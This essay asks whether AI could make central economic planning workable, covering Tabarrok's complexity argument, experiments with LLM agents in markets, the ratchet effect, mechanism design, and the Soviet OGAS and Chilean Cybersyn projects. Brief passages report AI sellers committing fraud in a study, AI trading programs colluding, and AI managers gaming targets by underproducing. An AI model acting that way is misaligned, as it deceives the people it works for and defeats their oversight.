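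A planner could get some of the same benefit by testing any idea that seemed to have even a small chance. It could also consult fifty AI systems with different training and fund an idea if any one of them recommended it. Boettke and colleagues reply that firms will have AI too, and that together they will always use more knowledge than one planning board with a powerful computer. That is plausible if the board relies on one AI system, but less so if it runs a million in different places.

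A more basic difference is who pays for failures. The Cosmos Institute points out that an entrepreneur who bets wrongly loses their own capital. Entrepreneurs often use other people's money too, but those investors chose to take part. When a planner's trial fails, everyone shares the cost, including people who thought it was a bad idea. The Cosmos Institute also warns that a society that abolished its price system would be making one enormous bet it could not reverse. A planner could reduce that risk by starting with one industry or region and keeping markets elsewhere, which would also give the planner real prices for comparison.

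The planner would also decide who could try new methods. Hayek thought that these spread because a few people experiment with them and others then have to follow, and that discovery fails if the majority can stop those few. Morita could overrule his colleagues because he was Sony's co-founder. If Sony had turned him down, he could have looked for other investors or started another company. In a planned economy, the planner's refusal would usually have been final.

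To avoid this, a planner could set aside some steel, labour and shop space for anyone who wanted to try something, without asking whether the idea was good. Even 2 per cent of the economy might produce many new products. But when one of them succeeded and its inventor wanted a factory, the planner could still refuse to provide it. Letting the inventor buy steel from any willing seller instead would make that part of the economy a market.

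## Does AI make the economy more complex as fast as it helps the planner?

While a planner used advanced AI to plan the economy, firms would use it to design products and choose suppliers, and households would use it to shop. The economist Alex Tabarrok thinks this would cancel out the planner's advantage. He made the argument in *Will an AI Ever Be Able To Centrally Plan an Economy?* (2018) and returned to it seven years later in *AIs and Spontaneous Order*, both published on Marginal Revolution.

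Tabarrok accepts, for the sake of argument, that today's computers could run a small economy of around 1800. But in a modern economy, firms and individuals also use AI to make decisions, so the planner's AI would have to account for what all the other AIs decide. He does not expect any AI to be far enough ahead of the others to do this. He argues that more computing power makes the planner more capable but also makes the economy more complex, so organising it perfectly gets no easier. He expects an economy of "von Neumanns" (after the mathematician John von Neumann), autonomous agents that buy, sell and strategise.

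A baker today might sell twenty kinds of bread and change her flour order once a month. With an AI agent, she could bake to each customer's taste and switch mills whenever another offered a better price. The planner would have more products to track, and its information would go out of date sooner.

Complexity has several definitions, and *The political economy of complexity* (Moreno-Casas, Espinosa and Wang, 2022) begins with the best known, then uses complexity theory to judge proposals for planning by computer. More kinds of bread, for example, make the planner's calculation longer. Agents that react to one another make it longer too, and also make its results harder to predict. Tabarrok's argument is mainly about these agents.

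### How much computing a planner would need

A small model, which is only an illustration, shows what the argument depends on. Suppose the planner holds a share s of all computing power and private agents hold the rest. To follow what one unit of private computing is doing, the planner needs c units of its own. It can keep up only if:

s ≥ c × (1 − s), which simplifies to s ≥ c/(1 + c)

If c is 0.1, the planner needs about 9 per cent of all computing power. If c is 1, it needs half, and if c is 10, it needs 91 per cent.

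The total amount of computing does not affect how well the planner keeps up, so making every computer a thousand times faster would change nothing if s and c stayed the same. Tabarrok is therefore right that faster computers alone would not make planning easier, but in this model they would not make it harder either. His claim that no AI will be far ahead of the others is a claim about s, and it would be wrong if one government or company controlled most advanced AI.

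Human planners could never have a large share of a country's thinking power, because everyone has a brain of their own. A ministry with a million officials in a country of 200 million people has half a per cent of the brains, so it could keep up only if c were about 0.005 or less. But one owner can hold any amount of computing power, so AI could give a planner a larger share than any ministry has had.

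The model also treats c as fixed. If agents react to one another in more complicated ways as their number grows, c will rise, and an economy with more computing will be harder to plan. But c will fall if the planner can summarise a million agents as easily as a thousand.

### Can a planner summarise what agents do?

Alistair, a commenter on Marginal Revolution's 2018 post, objected that the planner does not need a full model of every AI, just as you don't need a full model of a cleverer person to guess what they would like for lunch. He argued that a firm run by an AI is no more mysterious to a planner than one run by a person, and that economists have always used simplified models of people.

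Another commenter replied with an example in which workshops can make a product from copper or silver, and the planner's rough model treats the two as equally good. Each workshop's AI detects that copper is very slightly better because the scraps will be useful later. The planner expects half the workshops to want copper, but all of them ask for it. When the planner rations copper, they all ask for silver. Alistair answered that a planner would tell each workshop which metal to use. That would end the swings and make the plan enforceable, but slightly inefficient because some copper scraps would be wasted.

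Recent experiments with AI agents suggest that c can be very low in some conditions. Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, studied EconAgent, a simulated economy in which an AI decides each month whether a household works and how much it spends. He replaced each AI with a formula with twelve adjustable numbers, fitted to a few thousand of an AI's decisions. Collecting 3,000 decisions cost $0.44, and the formulas ran on a laptop.

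EconAgent produced a Phillips curve, the tendency for inflation to be lower when unemployment is higher, with a correlation of about −0.62. Itkin's formulas gave about −0.67 when he fitted them to one AI model, but −0.78 and −0.84 for related models. A planner could therefore have predicted the general pattern with little computation, but to get the exact figure it would have needed to know which AI the households used.

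The accuracy of such a summary depends on what the agents can see. If they all react to one signal, such as the national inflation rate, the error shrinks as the population grows, halving each time the number of agents quadruples. If each community shares its own mistaken view of that signal, adding agents to the same communities does not remove the error. Itkin could reduce it by modelling each community separately. This pattern held for twelve of the thirteen sets of decisions he tested, which came from five companies' models. If the planner models each community separately, the work grows with the number of communities instead of the number of agents.

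Sometimes the planner needs still more detail. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) simulated 1,000 AI agents that decided whether to share a political post after learning how many of the accounts they followed had shared it. An agent almost never shared a post when two of the ten accounts it followed had done so. When 20 out of 100 had shared it, the probability was between 20 and 94 per cent, depending on the post. Forecasts based only on the fraction of followed accounts that had shared a post were often badly wrong, but forecasts that also used the number of accounts followed worked well and predicted when a post would suddenly spread through most of the network.

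Baumann and Starnini point out that researchers can ask an AI agent a question hundreds of times, changing one detail at a time, and that its answers will match how it behaves in the group. Nobody can test a human shopper this way. If the planner had copies of the agents, an economy of AI agents might therefore be easier to predict than one of people, contrary to Tabarrok's argument. But the agents in this experiment had no memory and no reason to hide anything. Private firms would not want the planner to have a copy of the AI that sets their prices, and another commenter on Tabarrok's post argued that hiding a plan takes less computing than detecting one.

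### Totals and details

A planner that needs only totals has a much easier task, because errors about individuals partly cancel out. Suppose its forecast of each household's bread purchases is typically wrong by 50 per cent. If the errors are independent, its forecast of the total for a million similar households will typically be wrong by only 0.05 per cent. The errors will not cancel out if something affects all the households at once, such as a rumour that makes everyone buy bread on the same morning.

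Mises Wire says planners may be able to forecast the general shape of events, which Hayek called "pattern predictions", but not exact magnitudes. The bread example shows that this view is too pessimistic about large totals, but it fits individual transactions well. In *Project Deal*, Anthropic ran its office marketplace four times with the same 69 people and belongings. An agent using the stronger of two Claude models sold a broken folding bike for $65 in one run, while an agent using the weaker model sold it to the same buyer for $38 in another. Across items that sold more than once, sellers with the stronger model got $2.68 more on average. A planner could use that average to forecast total sales, but it would be a poor guide to the price of one bike.

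How much detail a planner needs depends on what it wants to control. To decide how much steel the country should make, it needs to know roughly how much the factories will use in total. To decide which factory gets each delivery, it has to track every factory, so c is much higher.

### What AI cannot predict

Cass Sunstein, a professor at Harvard Law School, thinks AI's limits as a forecaster also limit planning. In *The AI Calculation Debate* (2024), he argues that no AI could have predicted in 2005 that Taylor Swift would become a worldwide sensation, or in 2006 that Barack Obama would win the presidency in 2008. He thinks the obstacle is a lack of data, not randomness.

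The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously* describes two limits on prediction in Sunstein's argument. Some outcomes, such as a coin flip, depend on more variables than anyone can measure. Outcomes are harder still to predict in systems whose parts influence one another. People like a song partly because other people like it, so its success may depend on who happens to hear it first. Sunstein also cites a contest in which 160 research teams used years of data about families with unmarried parents to predict how those families would fare several years later, and the teams' models did only slightly better than chance.

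He concedes that an AI with enough data might give an accurate range of probabilities, and that these ranges may narrow as AI improves, though in some cases never by much. Harvard Law School's *What AI's good at and what it's not*, a report of a talk about his book *Imperfect Oracle*, also includes revolutions among the things AI cannot predict.

A planner would not need most of these predictions. It has to know roughly how many wedding cakes to bake, but not who will marry whom. It could also release a hundred songs and promote the ones people replay, without predicting the hits.

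### Steering by feedback

Lange's planning board would work similarly, adjusting prices in response to shortages and surpluses instead of forecasting demand. It wouldn't need to model how private AIs reason, because it would respond only to their total orders. For this kind of planner, c could be tiny even if the agents were far more intelligent than the planner.

But feedback works badly when it arrives late. Suppose demand for bread jumps from 100 to 120 loaves a day, and the planner corrects output each day by the latest reported shortage or surplus. If reports arrive the next day, the planner bakes the right number that day. If they take two more days to arrive, the planner keeps adding loaves after the shortage has ended, and output climbs to 160, falls to 40 and then rises to 260. If, with the same delay, the planner corrects only a fifth of the reported gap each day, output comes within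 one loaf of demand by the eighth day and stays there. AI could help both by speeding up the reports and by working out how strongly to react.

Agents can cause swings too. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave each of 16 AI agents one job to run on either of two simulated servers. In one test, the first server could handle six jobs a round and the second only two. When the agents could see how many requests each server had received, all 16 chose the first. The ten that failed then switched to the second, and the eight still waiting after that went back to the first. Jobs finished sooner when the agents could not see the request counts.

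In another test, the first server failed and then recovered, but the official report was two rounds out of date and still listed it as unavailable. Telling the agents that such a recovery was possible cut missed deadlines from 61 to 7 per cent in one version. But when nine agents learned that the first server was working again, groups using one of the models all went to it and completed six jobs, although the two servers together could have completed eight. All five models tested left some capacity unused. Ezaki and colleagues improved the result for two of them by giving each agent a different, unexplained number, after which the agents made more varied choices.

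A planner could have solved this problem by sending seven agents to one server and two to the other, or a market could have done so by charging more for the busier server. The agents had neither a planner nor prices, so the experiment does not show which works better. It does suggest that copies of one AI may all react to a planner's announcement in the same way.

Spare capacity also helps prevent overload. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) had seven small AI models compete for a shared resource. When fewer than about half of them could use it at once, varied agents that learned from experience overloaded it more often than simple identical ones. When there was more room, the varied agents almost never overloaded it. But the simple agents had an advantage because Johnson had set them to request the resource at a rate that matched its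 capacity, much as a planner might.

Sunstein's limit on predicting interacting systems matters most for decisions that a planner cannot quickly correct. A power station may take ten years to build, and demand for it will depend on inventions, fashions and elections that influence one another. The planner will have spent the money before learning whether the forecast was right. Private investors cannot predict these things either, but they can make different guesses, while a single planner may base every power station on the same guess.

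### Markets run by AI agents

Tabarrok assumes that trade between AI agents will help form useful prices. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) tested this by repeating a 1962 experiment by the economist Vernon Smith. Eleven buyers and eleven sellers traded an imaginary good. Each knew only the most it could pay or the least it could accept, and anyone could post an offer or accept one. In theory, six trades should take place at $2.00.

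By the fifth round, prices among Smith's human traders typically differed from this price by 3.5 per cent. Prices in the best AI group, which used a small version of GPT-5.4, still differed by 11.7 per cent, and the group achieved 91 per cent of the possible gains from trade. The full-sized version achieved only 36 to 67 per cent of the possible gains, depending on the round. Its agents kept improving their offers one cent at a time, and many rounds ended before they had agreed to a trade. Struski and colleagues warn that they did not design the experiment to test the effect of model size.

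AI agents can also do worse when they have more choice. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated 100 customers and 300 businesses, all represented by AI. When the number of search results rose from three to 100, customers' total gains fell by 4 per cent with one model and by 65 per cent with another. Agents tended to accept the first proposal they received, so a quick reply was worth 10 to 30 times as much as a better offer. When the software showed each customer the three best matches, the best models came close to the ideal result. A good central directory might therefore improve such a market without central planning of production.

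In markets where sellers know more than buyers about what the buyers need, such as car repair, AI agents may do worse than people. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) reports that AI buyers looked mainly at prices, that AI sellers got away with widespread fraud, and that most customers in a market went to a single seller. A planner could follow one large seller more easily than fifty small ones, but the customers would be no better off.

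These agents were often both predictable and inefficient. An agent that always raises its bid by a cent is easy to model, but it misses good trades. More capable agents may trade better, and people could also write market rules that suit them. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) reports that the shared biases of AI agents change with the size of the group, so a planner could not safely test ten agents and assume that ten million would behave the same way as the ten.

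None of these experiments directly tests Tabarrok's argument, because none includes a planner. Researchers could test it by giving the agents and an outside forecaster better models in equal steps and checking whether the forecasts get worse. They could then repeat the test with more agents to see how c changes.

### Restricting private AI

A planner that could not keep up might try to make the economy simpler. Suppose it has half of all computing power and c is 10. It can then follow only a tenth of private computing, so it would have to shut down the other nine-tenths. The planner would gain control, but firms would lose most of the AI that helped them cut costs and invent products. The planner could take over those computers instead, but then it would have to do the work firms had used them for.

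Soviet experience suggests the loss could be large. Frey's essay for the IMF describes Zelenograd, a city the Soviet government built near Moscow as its answer to Silicon Valley. Inventors in California moved between start-ups that ran many experiments at once, while officials in Moscow directed the work in Zelenograd. The Soviet Union had plenty of scientists but failed to exploit the computer.

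The planner could also reduce variety. If it allowed ten kinds of shoe instead of ten thousand, it would have far less to calculate and its forecasts would be more accurate, but more people would have shoes that didn't fit. Some standardisation does people very little harm, as with electric plugs and shipping containers. But the planner would struggle to know which differences mattered to people, since it could no longer see what they would have bought.

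A less drastic policy would let firms use AI but require them all to use one approved model. The planner could then test its own copy to predict how firms would react to a new price or a shortage. But firms using the same model might all rush to the same supplier, as the agents in the server experiment did, and reject the same unusual ideas. Letting each firm train its model differently would reduce both problems, but the planner's copy would then predict the firms' behavior less accurately.

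## How would people and firms respond to an AI planner?

People also react to the planner, so a plan can change the facts it is based on. Suppose a million households each buy a kilo of flour a week and keep one spare kilo at home. A planner sees steady sales of a million kilos a week, decides the shops' reserves are wasteful and cuts them. One late delivery then empties the shelves for a few days. Every household now wants four spare kilos, so they try to buy three million extra kilos at once. The sales records were accurate, but households bought that way only while they trusted the shops to have flour.

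In *Simple Rules for a Complex World with Artificial Intelligence*, Fernández-Villaverde (2020) argues that machine learning faces three barriers in public policy, each more serious than the last: there is too little relevant data, people change their behaviour when the rules change, and they have reasons not to tell a planner the truth.

### Too little data

Fernández-Villaverde's rule of thumb is that a complex neural network needs about ten million labelled examples. Amazon has enough data, with around 105 million American Prime customers, but the US central bank doesn't. Reliable quarterly figures for American output, consumption and investment began in 1947, so by the end of 2019 they covered only 292 quarters. The early figures also become less useful each year, because finance has changed and the economy has moved from manufacturing to services.

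This barrier has weakened since 2020. Fernández-Villaverde was thinking of programs that learn one task from many examples. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) calls large language models different in kind from these programs, because they accept almost any text and can take part in arguments about causes. A planner that ran the shops would also have at least as many sales records as Amazon. But it would still have few examples of economy-wide events, such as banking crises, and none of life under untried rules.

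### Behaviour that changes with the rules

The flour buyers illustrate the Lucas critique. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that patterns in economic data may no longer hold when policy changes, because people formed their habits under the old policy.

Fernández-Villaverde's example is his weekly flight from Philadelphia to Boston. He bought a business-class seat if it was cheap enough, and otherwise bought an economy seat and hoped for a free upgrade. With enough sales data, American Airlines could have estimated the price at which he would switch. Then the airline changed its upgrade rules to favour people who bought expensive long-distance tickets, as he did. Because he was now more likely to be upgraded, he was less willing to pay for business class, but the airline could not have estimated how much less from its old data.

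To predict that, the airline would need a model of what the new rules didn't change, such as his dislike of risk. Economists call these features "deep parameters", and *Fiscal policies in the Federation of Bosnia and Herzegovina* gives preferences and technologies as examples.

Governments may have made this mistake with inflation. *A framework for the analysis of self-confirming policies* summarises the economist Thomas Sargent's account of the rise and fall of American inflation, in which the central bank kept re-estimating the Phillips curve, the link between inflation and unemployment, and acted on each estimate. The bank ignored how its decisions affected people's expectations, and those decisions kept shifting the curve.

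A planner could try new rules in one town first, but a small trial may not predict what happens nationally. A coffee shop that moves its soft drinks away from the till learns how its own customers respond. If the government orders every shop to do so, the price of soft drinks may also change, and people will respond to the new price.

The planner could also test its rules on simulated people. *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins* (2026) proposes using language models for this, because older simulations required researchers to write every decision rule by hand. In *LLM Economist* (2025), an AI planner sets taxes, and AI "people" with different backgrounds decide how much to work. The planner's tax rates came close to those that a standard economic theory recommends. However, the simulated people could not learn new skills, and they adjusted their work within the same tax year.

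An earlier system, *The AI Economist*, trained the planner and the population together. Training was unstable because each time the planner changed the taxes, the population had to adapt. The designers made it more stable by starting with no taxes and raising them gradually.

These simulations partly counter Fernández-Villaverde's claim that we can learn very little about deep parameters from machine learning. Language models are trained on a great deal of writing about how people react to new rules, including rules from other countries and centuries. But the simulations' agreement with economic theory does not show that real taxpayers would behave the same way. To test that, the planner would have to compare its forecasts with what people did after several real policy changes.

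### The ratchet effect

Fernández-Villaverde considers false reports the hardest problem and uses his own department as an example. Every year, about 32 economists say which courses they would like to teach, and someone with a spreadsheet can find the best timetable in a couple of hours. But a professor who wouldn't mind teaching a large new course has no reason to admit it, because the extra work brings no extra pay. If the department asked people to name a price for each course, a professor would ask for more to teach a course he thought his colleagues hated. In a 2021 revision, *Has Machine Learning Rendered Simple Rules Obsolete?*, he called this problem "incentive compatibility in eliciting information".

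In a planned economy, managers have a similar reason to hide what their factories can do. Suppose a factory can make 120 units a year and its target is 100. The manager gets a bonus of $5,000 for meeting the target and $100 for each extra unit. If he makes 120, his bonus is $7,000. The planner then sets the next target at this year's output plus 3 per cent, or about 124. The factory can't make that many, so he gets no bonus next year or in any later year.

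If he reports that the factory can make only 100, and makes 100, he earns $5,000. His target rises to 103, then 106. He can meet it for seven years and collect $35,000 in total. Over those years, the country loses about 74 units that the factory could have made.

When planners base future targets partly on current performance, good results push the target up. Economists call this the ratchet effect. In *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, Weitzman (1980) describes setting targets this way as an almost universal feature of economic planning.

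Linz explains in *Ratchet Effect* that Soviet planners worked "from the achieved level", basing new targets on past output. A manager's bonus for meeting the plan was worth 40 to 60 per cent of his monthly salary. Managers therefore avoided exceeding their targets by much, even when they could. They ordered more materials than they needed, saved some for harder years and traded the rest for cash or favours. Some made extra goods, kept them out of their reports and sold them unofficially. In the late 1980s reforms, the government lengthened the plan period to five years to stop the ratchet, but bonuses still depended mainly on annual targets and the problem continued.

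Scholars disagree about the historical evidence. The economist David Granick argued in 1980 that Soviet statistics showed no ratchet. *The ministry, plan changes, and the ratchet in planning* replies that his Soviet sources prove it existed, and adds East German data showing that planners adjusted targets partly in response to performance. Keren, Miller and Thornton, in *The Ratchet*, calculate that under the usual Soviet bonus rules, the ratchet typically, but not always, kept factories below full capacity.

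A planner could remove the manager's reason to lie by promising not to raise his target. *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983) shows that a planner would always be at least as well off if it could bind itself in advance. But a planner can change its mind, and its successor may ignore the promise. Long-term schemes also take a lot of work to design, and the planner may later learn things that make the old terms look unwise.

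Without a binding promise, the planner in the model may have to pay a larger bonus at first to get productive factories to reveal that they are productive. Sometimes its best choice is to set terms under which the less productive factory shuts down, even though it would keep that factory open if it were planning for only one year.

AI could make long-term schemes easier to design. A government could even publish the planner's program so that everyone could see how it would set targets. But the government could still replace the program after a good harvest. Better information would increase the temptation to do so, because it would show exactly which factories could produce more.

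Soviet managers who missed their targets had the opposite reason to lie. *Forging Success* (Harrison 2010) uses court and Communist Party records to study *pripiski*, goods that existed only in a factory's reports. A buyer would notice that such goods had not arrived, so the supplier often needed the buyer to join in the lie. In July 1946 a secret decree ordered the courts to punish the practice more harshly. In four months they convicted 242 of the 249 people they tried. Most went to prison, and four offenders were sentenced to death. Yet in 1989 a Soviet statistical official said that *pripiski* were still "a system".

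### Rules that make honesty pay

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that looks for rules under which people do best by telling the truth. In his Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (2007), Myerson traces it to the socialist calculation debate. Hayek had suggested comparing economic systems by how well they communicate information, and in 1972 Hurwicz asked what incentive people would have to communicate it honestly.

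Myerson gives the example of a seller who values an object at either $0 or $80, and a buyer who values it at either $100 or $20. Each knows only their own value, and all combinations are equally likely. They should trade unless the seller's value is $80 and the buyer's is $20. Suppose a mediator asks for both values and sets the price halfway between them. A seller who values the object at $0 gets $10 or $50 if he is honest, for an average of $30. He therefore lies and claims that his value is $80, which gets him $90 half the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of $45.

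To give traders a reason to be honest, the mediator has to block some worthwhile trades. If it treats the buyer and seller alike, it must refuse at least one in six of the trades between an eager trader and a reluctant one, which amounts to at least one in nine of all worthwhile trades.

A market would not avoid this loss. Myerson and others proved that a trustworthy mediator who asks for honest reports can achieve anything that rational people could achieve under any other institution. Hidden information alone therefore gives markets no advantage over planning. Fernández-Villaverde accepts that there might be a way to assign courses that gets students to report honestly, but expects it to be too complicated for anything much larger. AI could handle the complexity. Trust is a bigger difficulty, because a factory manager has to believe that the planner won't use this year's honest report against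 him next year.

Groves (1973), in *Incentives in Teams*, designed a scheme for large organisations, with a planned economy as an extreme case. Each manager receives:

own factory's profit + expected profit of all the other factories, based on the reports − a fixed fee

Suppose the planner has one load of steel, which would earn $60,000 at factory A and $80,000 at factory B. If A's manager reports this honestly, the planner sends the steel to B, and A's manager receives $80,000 minus his fee. If he claims that A could earn $100,000 from the steel, the planner sends it to A, and he receives $60,000 minus the same fee, so the lie costs him $20,000. He has no reason to exaggerate because he does best when the steel goes where it earns most.

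The scheme also rewards hidden effort, since a manager keeps every extra dollar his own factory earns. But it is expensive. If ten factories earn $1 million each, the planner owes each manager $10 million before fees, or $100 million in total, which is ten times what the factories earn. The planner can recover the money through the fees, but it has to set each fee without using that manager's reports. If it raises a manager's fee after a profitable year, the ratchet effect returns, because managers have a reason to hold back to avoid higher fees.

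It could instead pay everyone a small fraction of these amounts, but a manager would then lose very little by lying. Groves acknowledges that the theory assumes people will go to any trouble for an extra penny.

He also assumes that managers communicate only with the centre. If they can talk to each other, B's manager could report that the steel would earn $500,000. B still gets the steel and loses nothing, while A's manager receives an extra $420,000, which the two managers can share. Soviet suppliers and buyers colluded in much the same way. The proof also requires that each factory's circumstances reveal nothing about the others', which is false for farms in the same drought. Finally, it requires that a factory's results not depend directly on another manager's decisions, but a tractor plant has to stop if the bolt factory delivers late.

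If AI systems managed the factories, the planner could avoid much of the expense, because it could reward an AI during training with a number instead of money. The planner would still have to make sure the AI had learned the intended goal. An AI trained to meet annual targets would have the same reason as the human manager to make 100 units. AI managers might also collude. Robson and Tosi cite research in which AI trading programs colluded in simulated stock markets.

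AI might discover better rules than economists have, but people could learn to exploit those too. *Deep mechanism design* warns that rules found by machine learning are not guaranteed to withstand strategic behaviour. People who know their choices will train the system may also behave differently during training to get rules that suit them.

### Can sensors replace honest reports?

A planner with good enough sensors might not need to ask people and firms for information. According to Gmeiner and Harper, many factories already measure production in real time, and phones record where people go and what they like. Often only the law keeps this information from a planner.

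Sensors could make some lies much harder to tell. If a factory reports 100 units, the planner could check its electricity use, its deliveries of materials and the lorries leaving its gate. A manager who reported goods that don't exist would need help from the supplier, the haulier and the buyer, or a way to fake all their data. AI could compare millions of such records every night, which no Soviet ministry could do.

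Hidden capacity is harder to detect. If the machines stand idle for two hours out of every twelve, the planner may guess that the factory could make 120 units. The manager can hide this capacity by running the machines more slowly all day and saying that higher speeds damage them. The planner could compare the factory with fifty similar ones, but their managers have the same reason to run their machines slowly. The planner could also send an AI engineer to test the machines. Advanced AI might estimate their capacity better than the manager can, which would make his report matter much less.

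The manager may also have an idea for rearranging the production line that would raise output to 140. No sensor can record it if he never mentions it. An AI engineer might think of the same idea, but if it didn't, the planner would not detect the missed improvement.

An AI planner could observe some of the effort people put into their work. It could watch every lecture in Fernández-Villaverde's department, for example, and judge how well each professor had prepared. But the planner would have to decide what counts as a good lecture, and Fernández-Villaverde points out that what students like at 18 differs from what they later realise was essential. If the AI rewarded clear slides, professors would spend their time on slides.

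Managers would also have AI, which they could use to work out how much they can hide before a factory's figures look odd, invent maintenance records that match the electricity meter, and keep several firms' stories consistent. Gmeiner and Harper mention drivers who put mannequins in the passenger seat to use carpool lanes. A better camera can spot a mannequin, but drivers will then look for a better disguise. Managers have the advantage of knowing what they are hiding, but the planner also has an advantage if it has far more computing power or controls the sensors.

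Even perfect detection of false reports only helps if officials act on it. In Harrison's account, local party leaders needed good production figures for their careers, so they often helped cover up false ones. Whistle-blowers faced retaliation, and the authorities did little to protect them. Colleagues can't intimidate a computer program, but their superiors may be able to switch it off or ignore its findings.

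In December 1958 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, launched a campaign to raise meat deliveries from 8 million tonnes to more than 20 million within a few years. The party leader in the province of Riazan promised spectacular results. His officials had animals slaughtered, including horses, and counted some deliveries more than once as they moved between provinces. An AI that tracked each carcass could have caught the double counting, but Khrushchev had praised the promises in public, so he had his own reason not to look too closely.

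### Who controls the AI planner?

Gmeiner and Harper think AI would shift the main difficulty of planning from calculation to incentives. They concede that AI seriously undermines Hayek's and Mises's arguments about calculation. But they expect AI to magnify the problem that officials and everyone else who can influence the plan will use it for their own benefit.

Elected officials would set the goals, but programmers would have to turn them into exact instructions. If parliament told the planner to improve health at reasonable cost, someone would have to decide whether it should buy a drug that costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and gives a dying patient two more months. Gmeiner and Harper argue that officials would be accountable for such choices but would depend on the programmers to explain them. Local officials could also influence the data, for instance to keep an unneeded factory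 open because it employs their neighbours.

Gmeiner and Harper argue that if the plan stops ordinary people from profiting from the shortages they notice, they can gain only by manipulating the information the planner receives. They expect entrepreneurs to do this the most.

Gmeiner and Harper's argument about programmers depends on technology that is changing. If AI writes the planner's program, a few programmers may have less influence, and officials could use another AI to check it. Gmeiner and Harper also say that an AI planner must take the information it receives as given, which underestimates its ability to cross-check that information. Their point about officials applies whether or not the planner is intelligent, because the more decisions a planner makes, the more someone gains by influencing it.

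### False reports in private firms

Managers in private firms lie to their superiors too. Freixas and colleagues point out that a typist who works fast is soon given more typing. Matejka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer (2020), in *The Ratchet Effect*, study whether raising targets after good performance, known as the ratchet effect, discourages senior managers and executives. They show that the tests in earlier research can find a ratchet effect where there is none, so we should be cautious about claims that it is common in companies.

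Private owners have an advantage in correcting false reports because they don't always have to discover the lie. Suppose a company's factory manager hides the capacity to make 20 more units. A rival that runs similar machines at full capacity can charge less and take the company's customers. The owners will see the losses and may replace the manager, even if they never learn that he lied. A monopoly faces much less of this pressure.

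Soviet factories felt almost no pressure to keep their customers. Linz notes that they did not have to cover their costs from sales, and with shortages everywhere, buyers could rarely be choosy. A planner could create some of this pressure by closing state factories that lost customers, but only if managers believed the planner would not rescue them.

AI monitoring would also help private owners. A company with sensors in every factory could detect idle machines just as a planner could, so better monitoring might improve planning without making it better relative to markets.

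## What happened when planning by computer was tried or simulated?

Two governments have tried to manage state industry through a national computer network. Soviet leaders refused to pay for one, while engineers in Chile had part of a network working when a military coup ended the project in 1973. More recently, a researcher tested a planner and two markets in the same simulated economies. The planner did better than both markets every time, but partly because of how the program treated the markets.

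### Glushkov's network

Anatoly Kitov, a Soviet army colonel who specialised in computing, made an early proposal for a network of underground military computer centres, with spare capacity for economic problems in peacetime. The historian Gerovitch, in *Computer Networks in the Soviet Union*, says the armed forces refused to combine military and civilian work.

Victor Glushkov, a pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), planned a civilian network instead. P2P Foundation's *OGAS*, named after the project's Russian initials, describes his 1962 design. A computer centre in Moscow would connect to as many as 200 centres in other major cities, which would connect to as many as 20,000 terminals at factories and other important sites. Any terminal could communicate with any other in real time over telephone lines. Glushkov also hoped to use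 the network for electronic payments and eventually do without money.

The state would still have made decisions by plan instead of by market prices. According to CIRSD's *The Soviet InterNyet*, computer models would have sped up planning by predicting where supply and demand would balance. If a steelworks fell behind, for example, its terminal could have reported the shortfall that day, and the computers could have worked out which tractor factories would run short of steel.

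Glushkov warned that if planners kept using paper, their bureaucracy would grow almost fortyfold by 1980, or about 23 per cent a year. Nobody built the network, and the bureaucracy grew far less than that. Planners saved much of the work by basing each year's targets on the previous year's output, which produced the ratchet effect. So the network might have let them plan in more detail, but they could still plan without it.

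### Why Soviet leaders turned it down

By 1970 Glushkov had a detailed proposal for the Politburo. New East Digital Archive reports that the party leader, Leonid Brezhnev, and the premier, Aleksei Kosygin, had promised to back it. But *Why the forgotten Soviet internet was doomed from the start* (Baraniuk, 2016) recounts that the finance minister told the leadership he completely opposed it. He said the country didn't need a national network because computers could already turn the lights in hen houses on and off. According to rumour, his real worry was losing power to the Central Statistical Agency.

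Cost was a better reason to object. By some estimates, the network would have cost 20 billion roubles, or roughly $100 billion in 2016 money, and it might have needed 300,000 staff. Soviet factories also struggled to produce computers on schedule.

The leadership rejected the national network, and in 1971 a party congress approved only more local systems. Santos Junior (2024), in *A Internyet comunista*, therefore calls the rejection partial. Some ministries wanted their own computers, and a system that Glushkov and Kitov created for the Ministry of Radio Industry became a model for nine defence ministries. The armed forces also had working networks throughout this period. So officials did not oppose computers as such. A ministry's own system helped it run its factories, but a shared network would have let outsiders see what those factories were doing.

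Benjamin Peters, who wrote a history of the project, contrasts these rivalries with the cooperation that produced the internet in the West. "The capitalists behaved like socialists while the socialists behaved like capitalists," he writes in a passage that Baraniuk quotes.

It is hard to say how much the network would have improved the Soviet economy. Anatoly's son Vladimir Kitov, who wrote software for managing tank factories, thinks it would have helped. Oleg Guimaoutdinov, who learned to program in the Soviet Union in the 1980s, remembers shops full of brown and black shoes that nobody liked. A terminal in each shop could have reported the unsold shoes the same evening. But a factory whose target was a number of pairs would have had little reason to change the style unless someone also changed the target.

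Most of the cost that worried Soviet leaders has since disappeared, because businesses in most countries already have computers and internet connections. But ministers who would lose control of their industries might still oppose an AI planner. Glushkov's failure is evidence about whether officials will accept such a system, but it doesn't show how well his would have performed.

### Five figures a day from each factory

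Salvador Allende won Chile's presidency in 1970 and wanted to reach socialism by democratic means. By the end of 1971 his government had taken over all the major mining firms and 68 other companies, and was finding them hard to manage. Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer at the state development agency, asked the British management consultant Stafford Beer for help. Medina (2006) tells the history of the system they created, Project Cybersyn, in *Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation*.

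The project could use only one mainframe computer, but the state telecommunications company had 400 unused telex machines, which could send typed messages over long distances. Medina's *Project Cybersyn*, an extract from her later book, explains that the team could therefore start without importing more machines, which helped because Chile was short of foreign currency.

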